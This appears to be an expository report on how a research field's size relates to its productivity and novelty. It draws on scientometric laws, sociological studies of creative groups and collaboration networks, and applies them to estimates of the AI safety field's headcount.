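# Research productivity and community size in emerging fields such as AI safety

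## The question, the rival answers and the terms used

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of science. Its practitioners count papers, authors and citations to learn how fields grow, who writes what, and which work later authors build on. They have counted papers per author since the 1920s, as *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) recounts. It is harder to determine how the size of a research community (the number of people doing research in a field in a given period) relates to what that community finds out.

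The question has the most practical importance in an emerging field, meaning a research topic whose number of active authors is still growing fast and whose boundaries are not yet settled. If such a field has doubled in size, a funder would want to know, before paying for it to double again, whether it is producing twice as much and whether the work is as new as it used to be. These two questions need different evidence, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the other.

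AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, is an emerging field in this sense. Because AI systems keep improving, its funders have to choose quickly between bringing in newcomers and giving established researchers more time and help. If growth makes the field less productive, hiring more people will improve safety less than funders would expect from the increase in headcount.

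### Three meanings of productivity

The table shows two ways a hypothetical field's yearly output might change as the field grows from 10 researchers to 100 and then to 1,000. In the last column, a "new" paper is one that combines earlier sources in a way no earlier paper did.

| Researchers | Papers if output lags (per researcher) | Papers if output leads (per researcher) | New papers if output leads (share of papers) |
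|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (2.0) | 20 (2.0) | 8 (40%) |
| 100 | 150 (1.5) | 250 (2.5) | 50 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 (1.0) | 3,000 (3.0) | 300 (10%) |

If output lags community size, the field publishes fifty times as many papers as it did at the start, while the average researcher writes half as many. An observer could correctly report a boom from the total or a decline from the average. If output leads community size, total and average both rise, but the share of papers that try something new falls from 40% to 10%, even though the number of such papers rises from 8 to 300. Whether that is bad news depends on whether one wants many new ideas or a literature in which new ideas are easy to find.

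Neither column of papers measures the field's progress. Suppose the field aims to make a certain battery cheaper, and the price falls by 10% a year however many researchers work on it. If the first 10% fall took ten researcher-years and the most recent took a thousand, progress per researcher-year has dropped to a hundredth of what it was, even if the average researcher now writes three papers a year instead of two.

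A claim that a field "is becoming less productive" could be about any of three quantities. *Output per researcher* is the number of papers divided by the number of people who wrote them, and it doesn't measure the papers' value. *Research productivity* is progress on a stated measure, other than a count of papers, divided by the research effort spent on it. *Novelty* is how far a work departs from earlier work on a stated measure, such as its citations, wording or combination of sources.

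Even the simplest measure of research productivity depends on how one divides credit among coauthors. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) lists the fifty authors with the most papers, and only one of them stays on the list when papers with fifty or more authors are removed. Analysts therefore often use fractional counting, which gives each of a paper's n authors 1/n of the credit.

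### Why growth might help or hurt

The optimistic view is that more people find more ideas. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1965) suggested a mechanism in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, where he described old papers as the raw material for new ones. He estimated that the average paper is cited about once a year and that it takes about twelve citations to produce a new paper, so the literature grows by roughly 8% a year. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) provides some support from six young fields. The number of papers published each year grew faster than the number of authors joining each year in four of them: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. It grew more slowly in research on H5N1 bird flu and on prions (misfolded proteins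 that cause diseases such as scrapie). But this evidence is about papers, and more papers do not necessarily mean more ideas.

Another possible answer is that productivity may fall because early researchers solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones for those who come later. In that case the field's size is not really the cause, since a field that stayed at ten people would also run out of easy problems, only later. Bettencourt and colleagues similarly interpret a falling number of papers per author as a typical sign that opportunities are shrinking and the field is dying. That interpretation fits their own bird flu case badly, because the field was very young and its number of authors was rising fast, with no sign of levelling off.

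A third explanation is that readers cannot keep up as a field grows. If it publishes ten times as many papers, nobody can read ten times as many, so readers may fall back on familiar names and famous papers and miss good ideas from unknown authors. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) presents a statistical model of the tendency behind this worry, in which a paper with many citations is more likely than others to get the next one. Price did not tie this tendency to the size of the field. He cited a study of the literature on vibrating plates in which citations per paper did not depend on the size of the citing literature. But that average can stay the same while citations become concentrated on fewer papers, so the study does little to settle whether concentration depends on size.

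Newcomers may also be less able or less trained than the founders. This is the most familiar form of the "dilution claim", which this report uses to mean that adding people to a field lowers the average quality or novelty of its work or hinders its best researchers. A lower average does not by itself mean that the field has lost any research, since weaker newcomers can lower it while every founder works as well as before. The field does lose research if the founders spend their days supervising and reviewing instead.

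Price's figures seem to favour the pessimist. Perhaps two-thirds of authors publish once and leave. They have about a 25% chance of seeing that paper cited, compared with about 70% for authors who continue outside the productive core, while almost all core authors are cited every year. But Price also noted that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they stay, and he thought that a good reception for a first paper helps persuade people to stay. We therefore cannot tell from his figures whether people leave because their work is weak or because it is neglected. The effect of training is easier to quantify. The model that Bettencourt and colleagues fitted to their six fields implies that people take between 1.4 and 5 years from first contact with a topic to publish on it. In a field that doubles every two years, at least half of the people at any moment arrived within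 the last two years, so a large share are still learning even if they are as talented as the founders.

Finally, small groups may think better. A group of ten has only 45 pairs, and each member can know what the other nine are puzzling over. A thousand people make 499,500 pairs and need journals, conferences and committees, where half-formed ideas may be less welcome. But big fields may consist of small groups anyway, which would weaken this explanation. Price found that research-front papers fell into clumps, each of which seemed to match a group of about a hundred authors, often one of his "invisible colleges". If a field grows by adding such groups, each researcher's working circle stays about the same size, and the field's total headcount doesn't measure it.

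These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, better training helps unprepared newcomers but doesn't help if a field's problems are exhausted.

### Exponential growth, then a ceiling

Price is the usual starting point. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, he observed that the size of science, measured by the number of journals, had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Pendlebury quotes the passage in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. In his 1965 paper, Price put the total growth at a factor of nearly a million over almost 300 years, or about twenty doublings of fifteen years each.

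Price knew that science could not keep doubling at regular intervals, because it would eventually reach a limit of people or money. Its growth would then follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. He thought the curve had begun to bend around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, where scientific manpower and literature had since fallen further and further below the old trend. He estimated that the passage from unrestricted growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, or 30 to 45 years, whatever the ceiling.

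Price described growth of about 7% a year as the difference between a "birth rate" of perhaps 17% and a "death rate" of 10%. A field can therefore look stable from outside while replacing a tenth of its people every year, and this turnover matters for any argument about newcomers.

Some individual young fields follow the S curve, but not all do. In the data of Bettencourt and colleagues, the cumulative number of authors on cosmic strings and on prions followed it closely. Cosmological inflation gained authors along a nearly straight line for more than twenty years, and quantum computing grew slowly for over two decades before growing rapidly. The reasons for slowing also varied. New measurements of the early universe counted against cosmic strings, and prion research had become underfunded by the late 1990s. A flattening curve is thus poor evidence that a field has grown too big, since contrary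 findings or a lack of funding may have slowed its growth instead.

### The square-root law

People arguing about growth use Price's other regularity more often, though they have less reason to rely on it. It holds that if a field has N authors, about √N of them write half of its papers. That would be 10 people in a field of 100 authors and 100 people in a field of 10,000. Price gave the example of a country with a million publishing scientists, where a thousand would produce half the literature and, he guessed, 70 to 80% of its important content.

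The law describes only how papers are divided among authors, so it would not establish the dilution claim even if it were exactly right. Half the papers could come from the square root of the number of authors whether output per researcher rose, fell or stayed the same. The law appeals to people who worry about dilution because it implies that when a community grows a hundredfold, its productive core grows only tenfold. In a field of 100, a core author writes nine times as much as the average author outside the core, and in a field of 10,000, ninety-nine times as much.

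*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* traces Price's law to Alfred Lotka's 1926 finding that for every hundred authors with one paper there are about twenty-five with two, eleven with three, and so on, with the number of authors falling with the square of the number of papers. Getting from Lotka's finding to the square root in Price's law requires an extra assumption, which Egghe and Rousseau (1986) identified in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law*. They proved that the law holds exactly only if the r most productive authors together have written A log r papers, where A is a constant. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the most productive author would have written nothing, so the law can only be an approximation.

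They then worked out how good an approximation it is when Lotka's pattern holds, which depends on how many papers the top author has written. If that number grows in proportion to the number of authors, half the papers come from about N^0.5 of the N authors, as Price proposed. If it grows only with the square root of the number of authors, half the papers come from about N^0.75 of them. In a field of 10,000 authors, that means 1,000 people instead of 100. The second case looks far more realistic, because the first would require one of the 10,000 to have written about 6,000 papers, and the world record that Price knew of was 3,904, by the entomologist T.D.A. Cockerell.

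The model in that 1976 paper departs even further from the square root. It has one adjustable number, which Price set at 1 or slightly lower, around 0.7, to match the known facts about authors. His formula implies that about one author in six writes half of all papers when the number is 1, and about one in eight when it is 0.7. This proportion hardly depends on the size of the field.

Counts of real papers look more like this fixed proportion than like a square root. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, constructed a probability distribution that obeys the law but found no empirical support for it as a model of publication productivity. Kwiek (2015), in *The European research elite*, studied 17,211 academics in 11 European countries and found that the most productive tenth accounted for almost half of all output. Price's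 law would attribute half to only 131 of them, the square root of 17,211 and less than one per cent of the group. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) reports that an earlier survey by Kyvik credited about half of Norwegian scientists' output to the top fifth. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* divides credit among coauthors and finds output more concentrated, with about 80% coming from the top fifth.

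These tests are imperfect because most of the samples pool many disciplines, while the law is about a single field. In a field of 100 people, the square root is a tenth of the field, so a sample made up of many small fields could show Kwiek's result even if the law held in each one. A better test would follow one field as it grows. Under the exact law, the top tenth of authors should write 50% of the papers when there are 100 authors and 75% when there are 10,000. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It finds that in Poland the top tenth usually produces between a third and somewhat over half of the output in every discipline and period studied, and that this concentration is stable over time.

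If that stability carries over to emerging fields, a field that grows a hundredfold would have roughly a hundred times as many prolific authors, rather than ten times as many. Paper counts cannot show whether the later authors' ideas are as good as those of the first.

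## What studies of small creative groups predict

People who doubt that later researchers match the first ones often have in mind a golden age, when a few dozen people who all knew one another had most of the important ideas, before the field filled up with strangers. People have told this story about the Impressionists, the founders of molecular biology and the early AI alignment community. It is hard to test because as a field grows, it also gets older, its members see less of each other, and the founders' disputes end or go stale. A loss of creativity could come from any of these other changes rather than from the field's size.

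Since the 1960s, sociologists and historians have studied creative clusters, small groups in close contact that they credit with an unusual share of new ideas. They emphasize different changes, so their accounts make different predictions about a growing field.

### Invisible colleges and coherent groups

Price wanted sociologists to study his "invisible colleges", the informal groups in which active researchers kept in touch, so he invited several people starting to work on the subject to a small conference in his office at Yale. Crane (1989) recalls in *How Scientists Communicate* that she and the others first wanted to know whether scientists in a research area formed social groups at all or simply read each other's papers.

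Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) used the finding that researchers form groups to model how a research area grows. An early discovery attracts a few people. The most productive of them take on students and collaborators and stay in touch with one another. Each recruit can bring in more, so the area grows exponentially. Once the members have solved the main problems or got stuck on them, recruits become scarce and growth stops.

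According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, proponents of this idea expect a discipline whose researchers have few personal ties to grow linearly instead of exponentially. Presumably this is because personal recruitment brings in newcomers in proportion to the people already there, while a discipline without it gains them at a steady rate. The inference isn't conclusive, since a growing literature could also attract more readers each year without personal contact.

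Size matters little in this model, because recruits become scarce only when the problems run out. Crane later called the model "highly speculative". It describes change over time, but each of the studies behind it had limited data from a single point in time. She still thought later research had mostly supported it.

In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared several groups that had changed their disciplines and found that they had acknowledged leaders, a geographical centre and a fairly short period of intense activity. Mullins's main case was the phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria and who helped to found molecular biology. From this case he drew a sequence of four stages, which Harvey (2012) sets out in the *Social Research Glossary*.

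In the first stage, a few scientists see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing of each other. In the network stage, they talk regularly in twos and threes, and a research success draws in others. In the cluster stage, three or more researchers with doctorates gather in one or a few places with their graduate students, write papers together and start to see themselves as a group, often with a name. The last stage is the specialty, which has its own posts and a regular system of training. By then the students have made careers elsewhere, no single institution can hold everyone, and much of the community spirit has gone.

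On this account, a cluster breaks up because it has succeeded. If the cluster made the work novel, novelty should fall when its members scatter, however large the field is by then.

Harvey points out that Mullins supports the generality of his stages with only a few unsystematic illustrations. Mullins also lists many things a cluster needs: a research programme, an early breakthrough, someone to organise the work, a place to train students, money and luck. He thought that most groups fail, and with so many conditions one can explain almost any failure afterwards. In a fair test, researchers would record the conditions before anyone knew the outcome.

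### Rivalry and limited attention

Rivalry is central to the work of Collins (2002), a sociologist who compared philosophers across Western and Asian history. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, he calls his main finding the "law of small numbers". Creative periods have at least two rival positions, usually three or more, and rarely as many as six. When one position dominates, he finds stagnation. When too many compete, some fail to attract students in the next generation and die out. He explains the upper limit by arguing that people can follow only a few positions at a time, so a field often has more good ideas than its members can notice.

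Schopenhauer is one of his examples. Schopenhauer had studied under Fichte and had good connections, but when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel was the popular lecturer, and people took Schopenhauer's philosophy for a variant of Fichte's. He found a following only in the 1850s and 1860s, after a reaction against Hegel made room for him.

The law supports one version of the dilution claim. If a field always has room for five lasting schools, one researcher in ten can lead a school when the field has 50 members, but only one in a thousand can when it has 5,000. More researchers might then produce more good ideas without increasing the number that receive attention. But the law limits only the number of schools, not how many people can belong to each.

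The law is also hard to refute, because Collins treats every discipline and specialty as a separate "attention space." A field that splits into four specialties would have room for four times as many schools, so someone who found twenty flourishing schools could defend the law by saying the field was really four fields. A fair test would have to set the boundaries between fields before counting the schools.

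Collins's findings about jobs and money are less favourable to the dilution claim. New philosophies tend to appear when the institutions that support intellectuals change. The reform of German universities around 1800 created careers in research, and the Idealist philosophers who took advantage of it soon split into rival camps. By the same reasoning, suddenly adding many jobs in a young field should produce more rival views and more creativity, at least at first.

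It is unclear how much of this applies to science. Collins leaves the modern natural sciences aside in the 2002 article. In his 1998 book *The Sociology of Philosophies*, he argued that from about 1600 Western scientists began to agree quickly on past results and to dispute only the newest work. The law also concerns schools that last for more than a generation, so most emerging fields are too young to test it.

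### Friends, retreats and scenes

Michael Farrell's *Collaborative Circles* (2001) covers much smaller groups, typically a handful of friends. His cases include the Impressionists, the Fugitive poets of Nashville, and Freud with his friend Wilhelm Fliess. The friends meet early in their careers, reject the authorities in their field, work out a shared vision in long conversations and then do their most creative work, often in pairs. Later they take on a joint project such as an exhibition or a magazine, quarrel and separate. These circles work because friends trust each other enough to share half-formed ideas that they would hide from a rival.

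Farrell's account predicts that a circle's creativity changes with its age even if its size stays the same. If a field's founding circle broke up in its tenth year, while the field happened to be growing tenfold, a graph of novelty against headcount would seem to show that growth reduced novelty, even if growth did not cause the break-up.

Parker (2026) gives more weight to setting in *Island Time*, a book about "theory groups", which are small groups of researchers who together develop a new scientific theory and try to win acceptance for it. His case is the Resilience Alliance, whose members study how ecosystems and societies cope with shocks. In *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012), an article on the same group, he and Edward Hackett attributed much of its creativity to short, intense periods of collaboration in remote places.

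If studies of small creative groups are right, people should have more new ideas after a small retreat than similar people who stayed at home. The effect should persist as a field grows, since a field of thousands can still hold a retreat for fifteen. Finding a similar comparison group is difficult because organisers invite people they already expect to have good ideas. An organiser with more good applicants than places could choose attendees by lottery and compare them with the applicants who were not chosen.

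The musician Brian Eno's "scenius" is the loosest of these ideas. He coined the word for the intelligence of a whole cultural scene, because he thought the artists we now call geniuses had depended on many lesser-known artists, collectors and critics. The idea doesn't specify a scene's size, membership or lifespan, which makes it hard to refute. If it predicts anything about growth, it predicts that leading people do better work when many others support them, which is nearly the reverse of the dilution claim.

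None of these accounts implies a maximum size for a field, since a large field can contain many small groups. They support the dilution claim only if growth breaks up small groups or stops new ones from forming. That may happen, for example if every newcomer wants to join the founders' group rather than start another, but histories of single groups cannot establish it. Large-scale results on team size cannot establish it either, since the number of people who write a paper together is separate from the number of people in the field.

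### Choosing only the successes

Scholars chose nearly all of these groups because the groups had succeeded. Suppose 18 of 20 celebrated groups were small and close-knit. If 180 of 200 forgotten groups were too, the trait would be equally common among successes and failures and wouldn't help predict which groups will do well. Historians rarely write about forgotten groups, so we usually don't know what share of them were small and close-knit.

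Stories about golden ages have two further problems of this kind. First, every large field was once small, so its founding ideas would have come from a small community even if small communities were no better at producing ideas. Second, a group chosen for its best decade will usually look worse in the next, whatever its size, because its success in that decade was partly due to luck.

Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, makes a related objection to the use of sources by Collins, whose work he otherwise admires. *The Sociology of Philosophies* relies mainly on histories that professional philosophers wrote in the twentieth century, and ranks thinkers by how many pages those histories give them. Fuller thinks that such histories make the past look neater than it was and that Collins accepts them too readily. For example, he argues that much of the interesting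 recent work in ethics has taken place in business, medicine, law and engineering, where a history of academic philosophy would miss it.

This objection also applies to the law of small numbers itself. An author who covers two thousand years of argument will sort each period's thinkers into a few schools to keep the book readable, and the law's range of three to six may simply be the number that fits in a chapter. Counting schools from records of the time, such as letters, journals and lists of students, would show whether the limit comes from intellectual life or from how textbooks are written.

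Studies of failure are rarer and more useful here. Ackermann (2006), in *Failed information epidemics*, describes how one or a few exciting publications can draw in many scientists, who publish intensely until others fail to confirm the discovery. Two famous cases are polywater, a supposed new form of water, and cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could take place near room temperature. To the people involved, the first months of such a field may have felt much like those of a successful one. Rapid early growth and excitement are therefore weak evidence that a field is having a golden age.

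### Close groups or bridges between them

Close contact may also matter less than contact with outsiders. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) argued that people in the same group come to think alike, so someone with contacts across the gap between two groups (a "structural hole") sees options that others miss. He found that managers at a large American electronics company who had such contacts were more likely to have ideas that others judged valuable. If the same holds in research, a field that grows by adding separate groups could become more creative, because there are more gaps for people to bridge.

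One study compared this model with Collins's, interpreted as the view that dense ties make people creative. It used co-authorships and acknowledgements from top journals in two interdisciplinary fields. Dense ties predicted creative success better in financial economics, while bridging predicted it better in research on language, speech and hearing. The suggested explanation is that the two fields foster different kinds of creativity. With only two fields, an explanation of this kind would almost always fit. Testing it would require more fields, and researchers would have to classify each field's kind of creativity before looking at its networks.

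Acknowledgements record conversations that co-authorship misses. Georg and Rose (2022) used the acknowledgements in 2,782 articles from six financial economics journals to map informal collaboration. The most central commenters were not necessarily the most productive authors or the most central co-authors, so a map of co-authorship alone could leave out some of the people who connect a community. More senior economists also tended to be less central. If the same is true of emerging fields, newcomers may depend less on the founders for advice than stories of a field's golden age suggest.

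Informal contact between researchers is correlated with success. Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties ‘more important’ than co-authorship* reports on a study of acknowledgements in twenty years of political science papers. Informal ties predicted publication success better than co-authorship did, even after the researchers matched scholars on seniority, institutional prestige and other traits. About a quarter of scholars appeared in no acknowledgements, and their work scored significantly lower on citation measures. This doesn't show that the contact caused the success, because people also seek comments from colleagues who are already successful.

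### When a field's collaborations join up

*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) gives a broader test of how contact changes with growth. It uses co-authorship networks for eight fields: string theory, cold fusion and the six whose growth Bettencourt and Kaiser had modelled before. Two authors are linked if they have ever published together in the field. Each network began as small, separate groups. As successful fields developed, most authors ended up in a single "giant component", within which a chain of co-authors connects any author to any other. Cold fusion never formed one, despite hundreds of publications.

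Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, an earlier report on the same fields, give the numbers. They found that the links in each network roughly followed the formula

links = A × N^α

where N is the number of authors so far and A is a constant. If α is 1, the average number of co-authors per person stays the same as the field grows, and if α is above 1, it rises. The estimates were 1.38 for cosmological inflation, 1.36 for string theory, 1.21 for both cosmic strings and quantum computing, 1.17 for carbon nanotubes, 1.12 for prions, 1.05 for H5N1 bird flu and 0.99 for cold fusion. With an exponent of 1.38, each doubling of the number of authors raises the links per author by 30%. With 1.05, it raises them by less than 4%.

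These figures are evidence against the simplest golden-age story, in which collaborators become strangers as their community grows. They also fit poorly with the idea that personal ties produce exponential growth, since inflation research had the highest exponent of the eight but grew nearly linearly.

Even as collaboration rises, a connected field can consist of small circles. If inflation research grows from 100 authors to 1,000, the formula implies 2.4 times as many links per author but ten times as many possible partners. In most of the fields, the two most distant authors in the main component stayed about 12 to 14 steps apart.

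Bettencourt and Kaiser think that a field becomes connected when shared concepts and methods allow separate groups to work together. Quantum computing fits this well. It grew without becoming more densely connected until 1994–95, when new algorithms gave it a common framework. They also point to postdoctoral researchers, who move every few years and carry their co-authorships from one institution to another. Postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, which might explain why the biomedical fields have lower exponents. To the extent that this is right, the networks reflect hiring customs more than ideas.

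The contrast with cold fusion is striking, but it rests on a single failed field. Bird flu research is not discredited, yet its exponent was barely above 1. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that public concern was driving the field and that it may not yet have had its own concepts or techniques. A network that hardly becomes denser may therefore belong to a mistaken field or to a sound one that grew in response to a practical concern. They also concede that joining up is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, since very large networks covering many fields can join up too.

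Even the claim that it is necessary may be too strong. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 preprints in condensed-matter physics into 50 topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts, without using information about who wrote them. The networks of 22 topics grew from scattered groups into a loose, treelike component and then a dense one. Another 17 stopped at the treelike stage, and 9 showed little or no sign of a large component. This sample is better than eight hand-picked fields because nobody chose the topics for their success.

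Citron and Way warn that a topic without a dense component may still be well established, since groups collaborate more in some fields than in others. Missing data can also hide a component. When they repeated the analysis with 660,000 articles from a larger database, ten mostly experimental topics formed large components that had not appeared among the preprints. If the link between two coauthors expires after two or five years without a new joint paper, some giant components form much more slowly or not at all, though quantum computing's hardly changes with a five-year limit. Expiring links seem better for studying present contact, because a paper that two people wrote together fifteen years ago doesn't show that they still talk.

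Differences in how often researchers coauthor also make fields hard to compare. Moody found that sociology's coauthorship network has had a cohesive core that has grown steadily since the early 1960s, but that quantitative work is more likely than other work to have several authors. A field can therefore look disconnected because one person can do most of its work alone, even if its members regularly argue with each other.

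Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, argue that in all fields, separate groups merge into one connected network in the same mathematical way, but the number of authors at that point varies widely. *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, another version of the work, covers seven fields. Five merged when they had between 60 authors (prions) and 178 (cosmic strings), roughly the size of one of Price's invisible colleges. Sustainability science had 5,054 authors when it merged, and nanotechnology had 5,605. A funder therefore can't infer from headcount alone whether a field is still a set of separate groups.

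These studies measured collaboration but not novelty, so they cannot show whether a field's most original work comes before its collaboration network joins up. String theory suggests that it need not, because its network joined up at only 79 authors, long before the field's "second revolution", a major change in its ideas in the mid-1990s.

### The predictions in testable form

Researchers have yet to test most of these predictions on samples that include failures. The table states them in testable form, and testing any of them requires data on both successful and unsuccessful groups or fields. Only the last row is about size itself.

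| Account | Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible colleges (Price, Crane) | Areas with many personal ties recruit exponentially, and areas with few recruit at a steady rate | New authors per year, with co-authorships and acknowledgements from the first papers onwards |
| Clusters (Griffith, Mullins) | Novelty falls when a cluster's members scatter, whatever the size of the field | Members' workplaces year by year, and novelty scores for their papers |
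| Law of small numbers (Collins) | Only about three to six schools outlast a generation, however large the field becomes | Lines of teachers and students over two generations, within boundaries drawn beforehand |
| Rivalry (Collins) | Of two fields of equal size and age, the one with several opposing schools produces more new ideas than the one with a single school | Citations or texts that reveal opposing camps, and novelty scores |
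| Circles (Farrell) | A group's creativity rises and falls with its age even if its membership stays constant | Dates of founding and break-up, and novelty scores for groups of stable size |
| Intense meetings (Parker, Hackett) | Participants have more new ideas afterwards than similar people who did not attend, in large fields as well as small ones | Later work of participants and of equally good applicants who lost a draw for places |
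| Scenius (Eno) | Leading people do better work when many lesser-known contributors surround them | Records of whole local scenes, including people who never became known |
| Structural holes (Burt) | People who connect separate groups have more new ideas than people whose contacts all know each other | Acknowledgement and co-authorship networks from before the ideas appeared |
| Joining up (Bettencourt and colleagues) | Fields with shared concepts form one large component, and mistaken fields do not | Networks with expiring links for many failed fields, with allowance for how often each field's members co-author |
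| Size alone | Novelty falls as headcount rises, even between fields of the same age with similar contact and rivalry | Headcount, age, contact, rivalry and novelty for many fields, each measured separately |

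## Counting a field's people, money and automated labour

To test whether a field's size affects its creativity, researchers first have to measure its size. They have to decide which work belongs to the field, find the people who do it and estimate how much of their time they spend on it. In AI safety, defensible choices at each step give totals from a few hundred people to more than ten thousand.

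### Drawing the boundary

A good boundary is a written rule that leads two people to sort the same paper or job the same way. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has published an unusually detailed one. It defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. Staff labelled articles using this definition, which they refined over several rounds. They wrote simple rules for predicting the labels, mostly from keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used those rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles automatically, on that set.

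The definition is deliberately broad, covering explainability, unwanted bias and robustness to hostile inputs as well as alignment with human values. But it usually leaves out research agendas, and it is less likely to include papers on public policy or papers that mainly reframe a problem. This matters for anyone studying novelty, because the founders of a young field often write those kinds of paper.

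To identify AI safety research for *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of academic publications for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers by November 2023, plus 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading, they kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a topic that few people worried about human extinction would consider part of their field. The researchers acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the early work on AI risk appeared.

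The two boundaries give very different counts. ETO credits Carnegie Mellon University alone with 646 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, many more than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept for the whole field. But ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that even under its broad definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research in data up to 2023.

The way a field's boundary is drawn can also distort its measured growth. Keyword lists written today tend to use today's terms, and may miss papers from 2010 that discussed the same problems under the name "friendly AI". The field will then seem to have grown faster than it did. To check for this, an analyst can sample old and recent papers that experts agree belong to the field and compare the share of each that the list finds. If it finds 90% of the recent papers but only 45% of the old ones, an apparent fourfold increase is really twofold.

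### Four ways to count people

| Way of counting | People it misses | People it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lists of known organisations | Researchers whose employer or department doesn't use the field's name | Support staff, and colleagues who work on something else |
| Authors of papers found by keyword or classifier | People who publish only online or not at all | Coauthors who helped once and never returned |
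| Self-description in surveys or online profiles | People who do the work under another name or ignore the survey | People who are interested but inactive |
| Members of training programmes | People who entered by another route, including most founders | Graduates who leave, and people who attend two programmes |

Author counts are the easiest to repeat, but they depend heavily on the counting rule. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. They call an author "pure safety" if all the keyword matches in that person's papers are safety terms, and "mixed" if the matches include both safety and ethics terms.

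The collection contains 9,634 pure safety authors, of whom only 1,233 had two or more papers in it. Including mixed authors raises these totals to 13,426 and 3,561. The count therefore ranges from about 1,200 to over 13,000, depending on who is included. The lowest figure probably undercounts even committed researchers, since someone who writes many papers has more chances to use an ethics keyword and be classed as "mixed". The highest includes anyone who contributed to one relevant paper in six years. None of these figures measures full-time equivalents, because a list of authors doesn't show how they divide their time.

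Counting researchers by how they describe themselves avoids having to judge their work, but labels go in and out of fashion. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) reports that 45 researchers had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance" in 2022, and more than 300 had by 2025. Some of them were surely new to the subject, but others may have worked on technology policy for years and added the tag when it became useful.

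Training programmes keep good records of how many people enter the field, but not of how many work in it at a given time. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. MATS, a well-known programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Less prestigious programmes may place a smaller share of their alumni. A count based on graduates also has to include people who took two fellowships only once and exclude those who have since left the field.

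Two lists can sometimes reveal how many people both of them miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. If one list of a field has n₁ people, another has n₂ and m people are on both, the estimate for the whole field is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If a staff list has 600 people, a list of authors has 1,200 and 240 people are on both, the estimated size of the field is 600 × 1,200 ÷ 240, or 3,000. This formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here because university researchers are likely to publish but unlikely to work for an organisation with "AI safety" in its description, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. A small overlap would still be a useful sign that neither list covers the whole field.

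### McAleese's counts of AI safety staff

The best-known headcount of AI safety uses staff lists. In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) did technical research and 100 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2025, he estimated that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two estimates | Yearly growth in his fitted model |
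|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

For the newer count, he listed 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, of which 67 organisations and 604 FTEs were still active. He found them with Google Search and Google's AI research tool, then made an informed guess at the size of each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs and Anthropic with 40. The list also includes groups that mainly train or house researchers, such as MATS with 20, so it doesn't count only people who do research.

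The two columns of growth rates differ because neither measures growth cleanly. The increase from the 2022 estimate to the 2025 one reflects both growth and a more thorough search. The technical organisations on the newer list that existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs, compared with the 300 he estimated at the time. For non-technical organisations, the figures are 294 and 100. Some of the difference comes from hiring since 2022, and some from organisations that the earlier count left out.

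McAleese's fitted model gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. Commenters objected that this overstated the early field's size, and McAleese agreed. It also makes growth look too slow, because the field can grow in the model only when someone founds an organisation. For the non-technical field he fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year, so percentage growth must fall over time and cannot stay at 30%.

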